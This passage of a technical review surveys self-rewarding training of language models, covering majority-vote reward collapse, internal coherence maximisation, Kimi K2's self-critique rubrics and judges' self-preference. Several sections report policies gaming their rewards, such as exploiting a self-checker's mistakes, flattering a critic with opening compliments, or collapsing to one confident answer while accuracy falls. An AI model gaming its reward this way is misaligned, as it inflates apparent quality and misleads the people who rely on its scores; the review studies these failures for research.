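Under the KL-penalised objective used throughout preference training, an exact update multiplies the probability of every response that gives the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales. If the majority answer had probability $p$, its new probability is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

The odds of the majority answer therefore grow by the same factor at every update. In this example $\beta$ is 1.44, so the odds double each time. On the first prompt, the model gives the right answer 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 35% of the time and other answers 25% of the time. On the second prompt, it gives the right answer 35% of the time and the particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Each vote uses enough samples to find the most common answer.

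| Updates | Accuracy, first prompt | Accuracy, second prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% | 41.1% |
| 2 | 73% | 16% | 44.3% |
| 3 | 84% | 9% | 46.7% |
| 5 | 96% | 3% | 49.1% |

The average reward rises from 40% to 96% on both prompts, so it does not show that training is improving accuracy on one and ruining it on the other. In a dataset with equal numbers of each kind of prompt, average accuracy would approach 50%, the share of prompts on which the first vote was right. That share can be low on hard tasks. *Beyond Majority Voting*, by Wu, Tan and colleagues, reports that correct solutions to complex reasoning problems are often in the minority.

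Luck also matters when there are few samples. If there are only two possible answers and the right one has a probability of 45%, a majority vote among three samples picks it 42.5% of the time, and a few lucky votes early in training could make the right answer the more likely one.

He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability converges to 1 at a geometric rate, assuming that the majority answer never changes and that each update makes at least a fixed share of the possible progress. The proof does not depend on whether the answer is correct. They then trained on four maths problems separately, with 1,024 samples per vote. On one of them, the majority answer's probability rose from 12.7% at the first step to 39.4% at step 10 and 99.8% at step 50. The odds grew by about 18% per step, much more slowly than the doubling in the example but with the same result.

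### Rise and fall on a full dataset

For their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with no instruction tuning, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems. The model wrote eight solutions per problem, and the most common answer served as the label. On three sets of competition problems, its accuracy at first matched or exceeded that of a copy trained with the answer key. Accuracy then fell while the voting reward kept rising.

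The other rewards also failed, in different ways. The probability reward led to very short answers, because each extra token multiplies the reward by a number below 1. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response scores 0.35 and a 100-token response scores 0.00003. Average log-probability and negative entropy don't penalise length this way, but the model raised both by repeating predictable text. Majority voting and self-certainty deteriorated most slowly.

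The team varied the sampling temperature, the number of samples, the KL penalty and the number of updates per batch of responses. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

Training settings also affected when collapse occurred in He et al.'s experiments, although the paper concludes that the starting model determines this and the settings don't. With majority voting, one update per batch kept training stable for a full pass through the data, while 64 small updates on the same batch caused collapse within 20 steps. The later small updates use votes and responses from an earlier version of the model. Training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per problem and within 220 with 16, but lasted the full pass with eight or fewer. More samples make the vote more reliable, but they also make it favour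 the model's current answer more consistently. A KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

### Training stage and model size

The starting model did make a large difference. Without instruction tuning, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while versions with more training lasted longer. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen base model collapsed by step 200, but a version of it trained on solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 kept assigning the correct reward to more than 80% of responses throughout. Ordinary instruction tuning didn't protect Qwen in the same way.

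Larger models collapsed sooner in both size comparisons by He and colleagues. Qwen3-4B was stable for a much shorter time than Qwen3-1.7B, and the 8-billion-parameter version of OctoThinker, a Llama model with extra maths training, collapsed about 40 steps before the 3-billion one. The team suggests that larger models are more sensitive to wrong labels. But they had tuned the settings on Qwen3-1.7B, which may have favoured small models. A larger model may also learn more per step and so reach both its peak and its collapse earlier. The collapse times don't measure how much each model improved before it collapsed.

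A separate test favoured the larger of two Qwen2.5-Math models. The team trained both on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, with the majority vote among each model's own answers as the only reward, then tested them on the same problems.

| Model | Majority of 1,024 samples, before training | Average accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 37.3% | 48.9% |
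| 7 billion | 50.8% | 68.1% |

Both models ended above the accuracy of their original majority vote, the 7-billion-parameter model by 17 points and the smaller one by 12. If training had only reinforced each model's original majority answer to each problem, neither could have exceeded that accuracy. The gains amount to about five problems for the larger model and three or four for the smaller one, so the comparison between sizes is weak. But the result shows that training on one problem can change a model's preferred answer to another.

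He and colleagues also tested this effect directly. They trained a model on each of 25 problems separately, using average log-probability as the reward, and its preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three. They then trained it separately on each of six problems where the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong. Two other problems went from wrong to right. However, these two had also become correct when the model trained on them directly, so they were more likely than most to improve. The experiment shows that training on wrong labels can help on other problems, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

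### Collapse as a test of the starting model

He et al. suggest using the time of collapse to choose models for ordinary reinforcement learning. They define the collapse step as the first at which the voting reward agrees with the true reward on fewer than 1% of responses. Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later gained more from training with an answer key. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the difference between a model's accuracy with one attempt and with 256.

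With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the seven models failed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. The test used 1.19 billion tokens, versus 6.66 billion for full training runs. Three models failed within 22 steps and the other four lasted at least 112, so part of the correlation may come from the difference between these two groups. If so, the test would be better at ruling out poor candidates than at ranking good ones.

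The paper says the measure needs no correct answers, but the measure is defined by comparing the voting reward with the true reward, which depends on correct answers. A developer without an answer key would need some other sign of collapse, such as the same answer appearing on unrelated problems, and the paper didn't test one.

### Why many problems are more dangerous than few

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. The model trained on 32 problems moved about half as far from its starting point, in KL divergence, as the one trained on 512. In another run on 32 problems, nearly all the initial votes were wrong, but accuracy on other maths tests still rose.

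Small sets may be safer partly because the training signal runs out. Most of these experiments used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Once all eight responses to a problem agree, each earns the average and the problem has no further effect. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) saw this when they trained on the 30 AIME problems. The model's responses came to agree on almost every problem, and accuracy then stayed high. A large dataset keeps supplying new problems, and the model can easily earn the full reward by giving the same answer to all of them.

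Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, gives a mathematical account of how the problems influence one another. In the simplest version, every problem has two possible answers, plus and minus, and the log-odds of plus on problem $i$ are

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

The parameter $u_i$ affects only that problem, while $v$ affects all of them and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. In a real model, $v$ could be a general bias towards short answers or towards a particular number. If a vote uses three samples and the favoured answer has probability $p$, the average push towards that answer is

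$$F(p) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This push grows with confidence until $p$ reaches 79% and then shrinks. Suppose half the problems favour plus and half favour minus, so that their effects on $v$ cancel. A chance shift towards plus raises confidence on the first half and lowers it on the second. If $p$ is below 79%, the first half now pushes harder than the second, and $v$ moves further towards plus. If $p$ is above 79%, the second half pushes harder, which reduces the shift.

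The number of problems matters because each problem's own parameter receives only $1/N$ of the training signal, while the shared parameter receives all of it. With more problems, each takes longer to pass 79%, and the shared bias has more time to grow. In Ding's simulations, collapse began when

$$\lambda^2 N \ln \frac{F_{\max}}{F(p_0)} \approx 2.6$$

where $p_0$ is the initial probability of the favoured answer and $F_{\max}$ is 0.096. With $\lambda = 0.1$, this gives a limit of about 370 problems if $p_0$ is 60% and about 10,000 if it is 75%. If every problem starts above 79%, the model predicts no collapse for any number of problems. This could explain why well-trained starting models last longer, though confidence protects them from giving one answer to everything, not from being wrong.

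Ding also tested the mechanism in a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. The theory could rank individual runs by risk, but its yes-or-no predictions were no better than always predicting collapse.

### Remedies and their limits

Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to avoid collapse when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO. The simplest was to stop early, using correct answers to 1% of the problems to decide when. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so a small sample was enough to find a good stopping point.

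They also computed the votes once, with the starting model, and kept those labels fixed while the policy kept generating new responses. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy. This suggests that fresh labels from the same changing model may add only instability, even though fresh responses often help. Fixed labels aren't always safe, however. When He and colleagues reused one batch of responses and labels for 1,024 updates, the voting reward reached its maximum and accuracy on all three tests fell to zero.

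The third remedy was to train only on the easiest third of the problems. This prevented collapse for three passes through the data and gave results comparable to training on all of DAPO with correct answers. Choosing problems by the size of the majority needs no answer key and worked about as well as choosing them by true accuracy. Ding's theory suggests that this worked because problems with large majorities start closer to the 79% mark or beyond it.

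Another approach is to reward rare answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculated how strong such a reward must be. In their simplest case, each response earns the probability that another sample would give the same answer, and a second term with weight $c$ pulls the model towards giving all $n$ answers equally often. They prove that there are three regimes:

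| Weight of the second term | With ten answers | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Below $\frac{1}{n}$ | Below 0.10 | One dominant answer |
| Between the two limits | 0.10 to 0.28 | Either, depending on the start |
| Above $\frac{n}{4(n-1)}$ | Above 0.28 | All answers equally likely |

In the first regime, the answer that was most common at the start almost always wins. A more practical method adds a bonus of $-c \log s$ to the voting reward, where $s$ is the share of samples that give the same answer. Suppose seven of eight samples agree. Each of the seven receives $1 + c\ln(8/7)$ and the eighth receives $c \ln 8$, so the rare answer gets a higher reward when $c$ is above $1/\ln 7$, or about 0.51.

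Hwang and Hwang tested this on 128 problems from Math500 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. After 200 steps without the bonus, the model had settled on one answer for 66% to 79% of the eligible problems. With the bonus set to $c = 0.6$, that share was below 2% in all six runs. The same bonus failed when they added it after GRPO had divided the voting reward by its standard deviation, because there it has to be two to three times as large.

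| Model | Accuracy, one attempt | At least one of 32 attempts correct | Best of 32 chosen by a separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.4% | not given | 60.3% |
| Majority vote | 48.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| Majority vote and bonus | 36.5% | 71.0% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept more correct answers among the samples but removed almost all of the gain in single-attempt accuracy. When a separate reward model chose among 32 samples, the untrained model did better than either trained one. Hwang and Hwang picked problems so that the most common initial answer was right on half of them. Plain voting therefore brought accuracy close to 50%, the limit in the two-prompt example.

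They also prove that a bonus that treats all answers to a problem alike never changes their order, so it can't correct a wrong majority. Correcting one takes information that distinguishes between answers. In *Co-RL* (2026), each model trains on the majority vote of another model, so a wrong majority in one can be corrected if the other's vote is right. This doesn't help when both models favour the same wrong answer. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole distribution of answers instead of only the winner, and penalises overconfident responses and problems with little agreement. A confident mistake shared by nearly all the samples would still be hard to detect this way.

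### Checking instead of voting

A model can also check each answer against the conditions of the problem. He et al. tried this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model may struggle to find a solution such as $(8-2) \times 4 = 24$, but checking it takes only simple arithmetic. They trained the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models on 4,000 puzzles, using each model's own verdict on its solutions as the reward.

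Both models became more accurate than with average log-probability as the reward. The share of correct rewards dropped around step 200, when the policy began to exploit the checker's mistakes, but it then recovered and stayed above 50%. True accuracy kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model started above 60% accuracy and passed 80%. It worked with either of two checking prompts, while the base model worked with only one.

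He and colleagues classify this as an external reward, alongside program tests and formal proof checkers, and argue that such rewards stay reliable as a model improves. That is true of a proof checker, but in this experiment the same model wrote and checked the solutions, so it was still judging itself. Self-judging probably worked here because the prompt listed exact conditions that even a small model could usually check. On sudoku, where smaller models couldn't carry out the check, self-judging had added almost nothing.

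### A convergence theorem and what it counts as success

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* seems to reach a more optimistic conclusion, that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model. It studies the log-probability of the whole response as the reward:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the model after $t$ rounds. In each round, the model writes $n$ pairs of responses, and a loss similar to DPO trains it to match the differences in reward. The analysis relies on a condition number:

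$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the model's own most likely response to prompt $x$. If that response has a probability of 50% on half the prompts and 1% on the rest, $\kappa_t$ is the average of 2 and 100, or 51. A lower number means a more confident model, and the lowest possible value is 1.

The first theorem concerns a single round. It shows that there are hard cases in which any self-rewarding method has a failure rate of at least roughly

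$$\mathbb{P}_x\left[\pi_1(y_1^*(x) \mid x) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\right] \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log |\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce. If the starting model is very unsure, one round needs a very large number of samples. For example, if a model's most likely response has 100 tokens with a probability of 90% each, the whole response has a probability of only about 1 in 38,000.

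For the second theorem, let $q_T$ be the share of prompts on which the model, after $T$ rounds, gives its top response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. With high probability, this failure rate stays below roughly the following limit:

$$q_T \lesssim \frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability that the model assigns to its top response on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top response and the runner-up. The result also assumes that the KL penalty is weak and that training can reach the best policy for each round's reward. Only the last term contains $\kappa_0$, and that term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $c = 0.01$, each extra round divides it by about 3.3.

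For a given $c$, this decay means extra rounds can at most halve the limit. The definition of $c$ includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ can't be larger than $1/c$, which keeps the shrinking term from ever being larger than the constant term beside it. A poor starting model still weakens the guarantee, because it makes $c$ small.

Under the theorem, a run also succeeds when the model becomes confident in its own top response, whether or not that response is right. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia 60% of the time and Canberra, the correct answer, 40% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, each exact update under this reward squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so Sydney's probability rises to 69%, 84% and then 96%. For $\delta = 0.05$, the run counts as a success after the third round. A collapsed model that gives the same response to every prompt with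 near certainty also counts as a success, since its condition number is close to 1.

The paper acknowledges that the early rounds don't fit an outside preference, and describes the later rounds as efficient statistical learning. But every round uses the same measure of success, which doesn't include human preferences or correct answers. The paper also presents the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, but in the Sydney example the model does amplify its own bias.

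## Self-judged training of large and commercial models

Few public experiments test self-judging above about 70 billion parameters, and companies rarely publish the comparison runs that would show how much it helps. In one such comparison by Anthropic, an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet did about as well on average with a reward model trained on the model's own labels as with one trained on human labels. Moonshot AI used self-judging to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, but K2's published scores are for the finished model, so they don't isolate the effect of self-judging.

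### Finding labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which looks for a set of labels that agree with one another. A pretrained model, before any instruction tuning, receives claims such as "response A is more helpful than response B" and marks each one true or false. A labelled dataset $D$ then gets the score

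$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

The sum measures how confidently the model predicts each label $y_i$ from all the other labelled examples. Suppose one claim is that honesty is more harmless than lying, and another is that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking its tests. If the first is labelled true, the model predicts that the second is true as well, so labelling both true scores well. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both labelled true.

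There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to about eight examples.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label the model finds most likely, given the labels so far.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries the consistent alternatives for that pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by $d$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ shrinks as the search goes on.

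With Wen and colleagues' settings, the search accepts a 5-point drop 61% of the time at first, so it can escape a bad start. After 2,560 steps, it accepts a drop of that size about 1% of the time.

Step 3 is necessary because the score alone barely penalizes contradictions. With $\alpha = 50$, raising the probability of one label from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 2.7 points, while a contradictory pair subtracts only 2. When the team removed the consistency rules, ICM almost always gave every pair in one dataset the same label. Such labels are perfectly predictable but useless, like the single answer that models give to every question when majority voting collapses.

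### From Llama to Claude

Wen and colleagues first tested ICM on Llama 3.1 models. The tasks were checking GSM8K solutions, spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca), and guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. The table shows test accuracy with each source of labels.

| Task | Known answers or human labels | ICM | Labels from GPT-4o |
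|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K solutions (8B) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA (70B) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Alpaca (70B) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Author's gender (70B) | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

The first column uses oracle labels except for Alpaca, where one person gave each training label and a majority vote of four people set each test label. ICM's lead on Alpaca is therefore over labels from single annotators. On the gender task, human annotators were right only 60% of the time, so the model was already more accurate than they were.

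On GSM8K, the untrained model scored about 48%, so ICM achieved roughly 96% of the gain from oracle labels, a higher share than any model achieved on the logic puzzles. But the GSM8K task was to classify solutions, not write them, and some of the gain came from learning the task's format.

On TruthfulQA, ICM did moderately worse than oracle labels with an 8-billion-parameter model and about as well with a 70-billion-parameter one. As with Gemma, the larger model came closer to its oracle result.

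The Claude experiment used 5,000 pairs of responses and a faster version of ICM, which splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one part and uses it to relabel the remaining part. Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on the resulting labels and another on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, then trained an assistant against each for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. A production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored the two assistants. They tied on average, but the ICM assistant was ahead on chat and safety and behind on maths and coding. It also learned faster, by a factor of 2.5 on chat.

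A tie with production labels is a strong result for a method that uses no human labels. But the result depends on the preferences of one reward model, and people still wrote the labeling standard, which was to choose the more "helpful, harmless, and honest" response.

For the question of scale, the accuracy of the reward models tells us more, because the team trained them on two Claude models.

| Labels from ICM | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
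|---|---|---|
| 512 pairs | 63% | 74% |
| 5,000 pairs | 69% | 79% |

These are average accuracies on RewardBench. Sonnet, the stronger model, produced the better reward model, but ICM's advantage over human labels was smaller on Sonnet. ICM with 5,000 pairs beat 512 human labels by 15.2% on Haiku and by 6% on Sonnet. Against 5,000 human labels, ICM was slightly ahead on Haiku and behind on Sonnet. This is the only comparison here that varies the strength of a commercial model, but two models can't establish a trend, and these two belong to different generations.

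Sonnet's human-trained reward model was more accurate, but the assistants tied. Static accuracy again did not predict which policy would be better.

### A preference the model does not hold

Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM was bound to fail. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". That poem always counted as better. The instructions only asked which poem was better, and ICM with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did no better than guessing.

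Nothing in the poems or the instructions could have revealed this preference. The labels that fit together best follow the model's own idea of a good poem, and a larger model would presumably have a firmer idea without knowing any more about this reader. Stating the preference would easily solve the problem in this case, since any capable model can check for a word. But ICM can't supply a preference that nobody has written down and that the model wouldn't guess, and finding out such preferences is often the reason for asking people.

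*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory that fits this failure. It treats ICM, debate between models and repeated self-labelling as ways of choosing the behaviour that is most likely as a whole under the pretrained model. If the model gives one set of labels a probability of 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million, the method chooses the first unless outside labels count against it. The theory therefore describes the whole training process as semi-supervised, with the pretrained model as the prior. A good prior helps when labels are scarce, but an unusual preference starts with a low probability, so learning it requires outside evidence.

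### Simpler methods and harder data

Later work makes ICM's results look less remarkable. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried methods that use much less compute on the same tasks. Fine-tuning on the model's first guesses, with contradictions removed, was almost enough on Alpaca and GSM8K. On Alpaca, showing the model one example with a random label brought its accuracy to within a point of what it achieved when prompted with correct labels. The original prompts also ended in a stray space, which may have lowered the untrained models' scores and made the gains look larger.

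The team could not reproduce ICM itself with the official code and the original settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the gender task, accuracy peaked near 65% and fell to 60%. Someone with no correct labels to check against would not have known when to stop the search. ICM is also slow, because every step rechecks all the labels so far. Labelling $n$ examples takes at least about $n^2/2$ runs of the model, or 33,000 for 256 examples and 12.5 million for 5,000.

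The original experiments used at most 2,560 training examples per task. With more than ten times as many, oracle labels raised accuracy by roughly another 10 points, while the simple methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed to between 50% and 55%. Fixing the labels in advance prevented the collapse but did not produce the gain seen with oracle labels. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this size. If ICM behaves the same way, it nearly matches oracle labels only on small datasets, and a developer with plenty of correct labels would lose accuracy by replacing them.

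They also found a leak in TruthfulQA. The consistency rule relied on certain answers to a question being either all true or all false, so one obviously false answer could reveal the labels of the others. This weakens the comparison between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, which relied on that dataset.

The benchmarks may be too easy. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets with three problems that real tasks often have, and tested prompting methods and probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) on them. They did not test ICM or fine-tuning.

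The first problem is that another feature can be more prominent in the model than truth. When the prompt included a statement that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2. Nearly every method sorted politicians' statements by political leaning, even when the prompt was about factual accuracy.

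The second is a training set in which almost everything has the same label. The task was to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on examples that were 99% or 100% safe. Methods without labels ranked a malicious sequence below a safe one at most 75% of the time. A probe trained on correct labels for a much easier task, comparing numbers, did so 87% of the time with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 67% with the 8-billion one. In this test, the larger model benefited more from a little outside information.

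The third is a question with no correct answer. All the methods were almost as confident about political opinions as about maths. An ICM-style labeller with this fault would give firm labels to questions on which people reasonably disagree, and a reward model trained on those labels would treat the questions as settled.

### Kimi K2 as its own critic

Moonshot combined self-judging with several other kinds of reward when it trained Kimi K2 in 2025. It describes a "self-judging mechanism" for tasks without checkable answers, such as writing a research report.

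| Task | Main source of reward |
|---|---|
| Maths, science and logic puzzles | Known answers |
| Programming | Tests that run the code |
| Instructions with exact limits, such as length | A program |
| Less exact instructions | A model as judge, with a check for false claims of compliance |
| Faithfulness to supplied evidence | A separate judge trained to find unsupported sentences |
| Safety | A judge model with a rubric for each task |
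| Writing, advice and other open tasks | K2's comparisons of its own responses |

The self-critique reward in the last row works in a loop:

1. Before reinforcement learning, K2 learns to judge from a mixture of public and in-house preference data.
2. K2 writes several responses to an open-ended prompt.
3. As critic, K2 compares the responses in pairs, using written rubrics, and ranks them.
4. K2 trains on the resulting rewards.
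5. Meanwhile, K2 also answers prompts with checkable solutions, and the results of those checks keep updating the critic.

The core rubrics cover clarity, engaging conversation and an objective tone. Other rubrics forbid tricks a policy might learn to raise its score from the critic, such as opening with a compliment or explaining why the response is good. Moonshot's data team wrote further rubrics for particular situations. Some rubrics are mandatory, but K2 can weigh the rest against its own judgement.

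K2's training loss for $K$ responses to one prompt is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(r(x,y_i) - \bar r(x) - \tau \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^2$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the version of K2 that wrote the responses. Each term is zero when training has multiplied the response's probability by $e^{(r-\bar r)/\tau}$. With $\tau = 0.25$, a response that scores 0.25 above average would become 2.7 times as likely. An error by the critic therefore changes the policy as much as a correct judgement of the same size.

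Step 5 is the main difference from the self-rewarding loops of Yuan and colleagues, which never used an answer key to correct the judge. K2's training keeps correcting the critic with outside feedback on responses that the current policy has just written, so the critic's training data stay up to date.

Moonshot's corrections to the critic come from maths, code and similar tasks, yet it relies on them to improve judgements of advice and prose too. Some skills probably carry over, such as noticing that an argument contradicts itself, but the critic can't learn from maths answers how long a letter of condolence should be. Evidence of transfer between very different tasks was weak in the earlier experiments.

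Moonshot also acknowledges that the rubrics penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single clear answer, so K2 may sound more certain than it should. Checkable tasks would correct this overconfidence only when the confident answer was wrong.

In July 2025, K2 was the highest-ranked open model on LMSYS Arena, a leaderboard based on blind votes from users, and fifth overall. That result reflects its pretraining, its supervised data and every reward in the table. To isolate the contribution of the self-critique reward, researchers would need to compare K2 with a version trained without it. They would need to repeat that comparison at several model sizes to show that the benefit grows with scale.

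In an experiment on agents, *RLVP* (2026) compared a copy of the policy, used to detect broken rules during a task, with a fixed program that checked the same rules. When every attempt at the task failed, training with the program worked on every run, while training with the copy's feedback had no effect. The copy caught every violation but also flagged about 6% of acceptable behaviour. At that rate, if 5% of actions broke a rule, more than half of its flags would be false.

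Freezing the critic made no difference, so the problem came from its false alarms, not from changes to the critic during training. Updating a critic, as Moonshot does, therefore helps only if the updates make it more accurate. The self-critic did no better as a reward when the rule depended on a person's intent and a program couldn't check it, although it was still useful for finding violations afterward. The result may not apply to K2's critic, which was trained to judge and has the easier task of ranking whole responses.

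### Later Kimi models

Moonshot kept the division between checkable and open-ended tasks in its next major model. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks with verifiable results, and generative reward models (language models that write out an evaluation) for general tasks. The main change is that generative reward models now also supplement verified rewards, including for coding and search agents. For example, a program can check that a website's code runs, and a generative reward model can then assess whether the page looks good and follows the instructions.

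K2.5's judges use several alternative rubrics so that the policy can't do well by exploiting just one. Moonshot presents these judges as an extension of K2's self-critique, but doesn't say in its description of the rewards whether the policy is still the judge. For some visual puzzles, the older K2 checks the answers, so the judge is a fixed, earlier model from the same family.

Moonshot also added a safeguard to K2.5's on-policy training. The software that generates responses and the software that trains the model can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, so even fresh responses are a little off-policy. The loss excludes any token whose probability has moved too far from its value when the response was generated. Moonshot found this essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls.

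*Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on general, agent and coding tasks. The model outperforms the other open models in Moonshot's tests. But the architecture, data and training recipe all changed between K2 and K3, so we can't tell from the improvement whether self-judging helps a larger model more.

### What programs and people still supply

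Other recent recipes also use programs to assign rewards wherever they can. In the general agent stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, the model completes tasks with software tools in synthetic environments. A program inspects the server's final state and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, whatever the model claims to have done. Compared with the checkpoint just before this stage, scores rose by 7.8 points on MCP-Atlas and 9.8 points on the retail part of Tau2, two tests of tool use. The gains can therefore be attributed to the stage, but no judge model took part in it.

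Cursor built the coding model Composer 2.5 from Kimi K2.5. As Lambert describes its training, a judge looks through the model's work for common bugs and inserts a hint where it finds one. The model then trains towards what it would have written with the hint. If the model gives the right next token a probability of 60% with the hint and 20% without, the training signal for that token is $\ln(0.6/0.2)$, or about 1.1. The signal locates the error, which a preference between two long responses doesn't, and the correction stays close to what the model can already write. The method still depends on the judge recognising the bug.

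Commercial training still uses human preference data. Anthropic had production-grade human labels to compare with ICM in 2025, and K2's critic started from preference datasets and used rubrics written by staff. The evidence that leading laboratories still value such data is Lambert's expert account, not purchasing records. Some of that value may come from the accompanying prompts, or from signals of how people use the product, rather than from the labels.

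Nobody has measured the best balance between human and AI feedback across all kinds of tasks. Lambert points to studies in which the best results came from sending the hard comparisons to people and most of the rest to a model. The same pattern appeared in the logic puzzles, where oracle labels mattered most on the harder ones, and in the Claude reward models. On the two hardest parts of the test, most of those models scored close to chance, and only Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels did substantially better, at 66%.

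## Self-preference and errors shared by generator and judge

A model that has learned the wrong dose for a drug will give that dose in its answers and then approve it when judging them. More samples or votes don't remove the error, because the generator and judge share it. A judge from another model family may catch it, but there is evidence that capable models increasingly make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. Most leading models of 2026 did no better than guessing when choosing between research proposals, a task with no answer key.

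### Votes that confirm a mistake

Suppose two judges each pick the better of two responses 70% of the time. The first is equally reliable on every pair, and its votes are independent. The second is right 90% of the time on three-quarters of the pairs. On the remaining quarter, it shares a misconception with the writer and is right only 10% of the time, so its average accuracy is $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$.

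| Labelling method | Labels right, independent errors | Labels right, shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| One vote | 70% | 70% |
| Majority of 5 votes | 84% | 75% |
| Majority of 15 votes | 95% | 75% |
| Only pairs where at least 12 of 15 votes agree | over 99.9% (keeps 30% of pairs) | 75% (keeps 94% of pairs) |

The second judge's accuracy can't exceed 75%, the share of pairs that the misconception doesn't affect. Requiring a large majority doesn't help either, because the judge's wrong labels win by margins as large as its right ones.

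A developer who had no correct answers to check against and compared the judges on consistency would probably choose the second judge, which is the wrong choice. Its two votes on the same pair agree 82% of the time, compared with only 58% for the first judge.

Larger samples have the same limit, as the West-of-N example of a judge misled by length showed. Real judges make both kinds of error. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma judge of logic puzzles looks more like the second judge, because taking a majority of three votes did not improve its results.

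### When a model prefers its own answers

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) distinguishes self-preference from self-recognition. A model shows self-preference when it favours its own outputs over texts by people or other models, and self-recognition when it can tell them apart. One doesn't require the other, since a judge that rates short sentences highly and also writes them will favour its own text even if it doesn't recognise it. Neither term implies that the model has any notion of itself.

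Self-preference isn't a fault if the model's own answers are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separated legitimate from harmful self-preference by checking whether the favoured response was objectively better. Models that did well on a task were also more accurate judges of it, and much of the self-preference in capable models was legitimate. Stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they favoured their own answers more strongly than weaker models did.

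A stronger judge can be more accurate overall and still be worse at correcting its own mistakes, as an invented example shows. A weak model answers 40% of prompts wrongly, and in 60% of those cases it prefers its own answer to a correct one from another source, so it mislabels 24% of all pairs. A strong model answers only 10% wrongly but prefers its own answer in 80% of those cases, so it mislabels 8%. However, a model can learn something new only from pairs where its own answer is wrong, and the strong model labels only 20% of these correctly, compared with 40% for the weak one.

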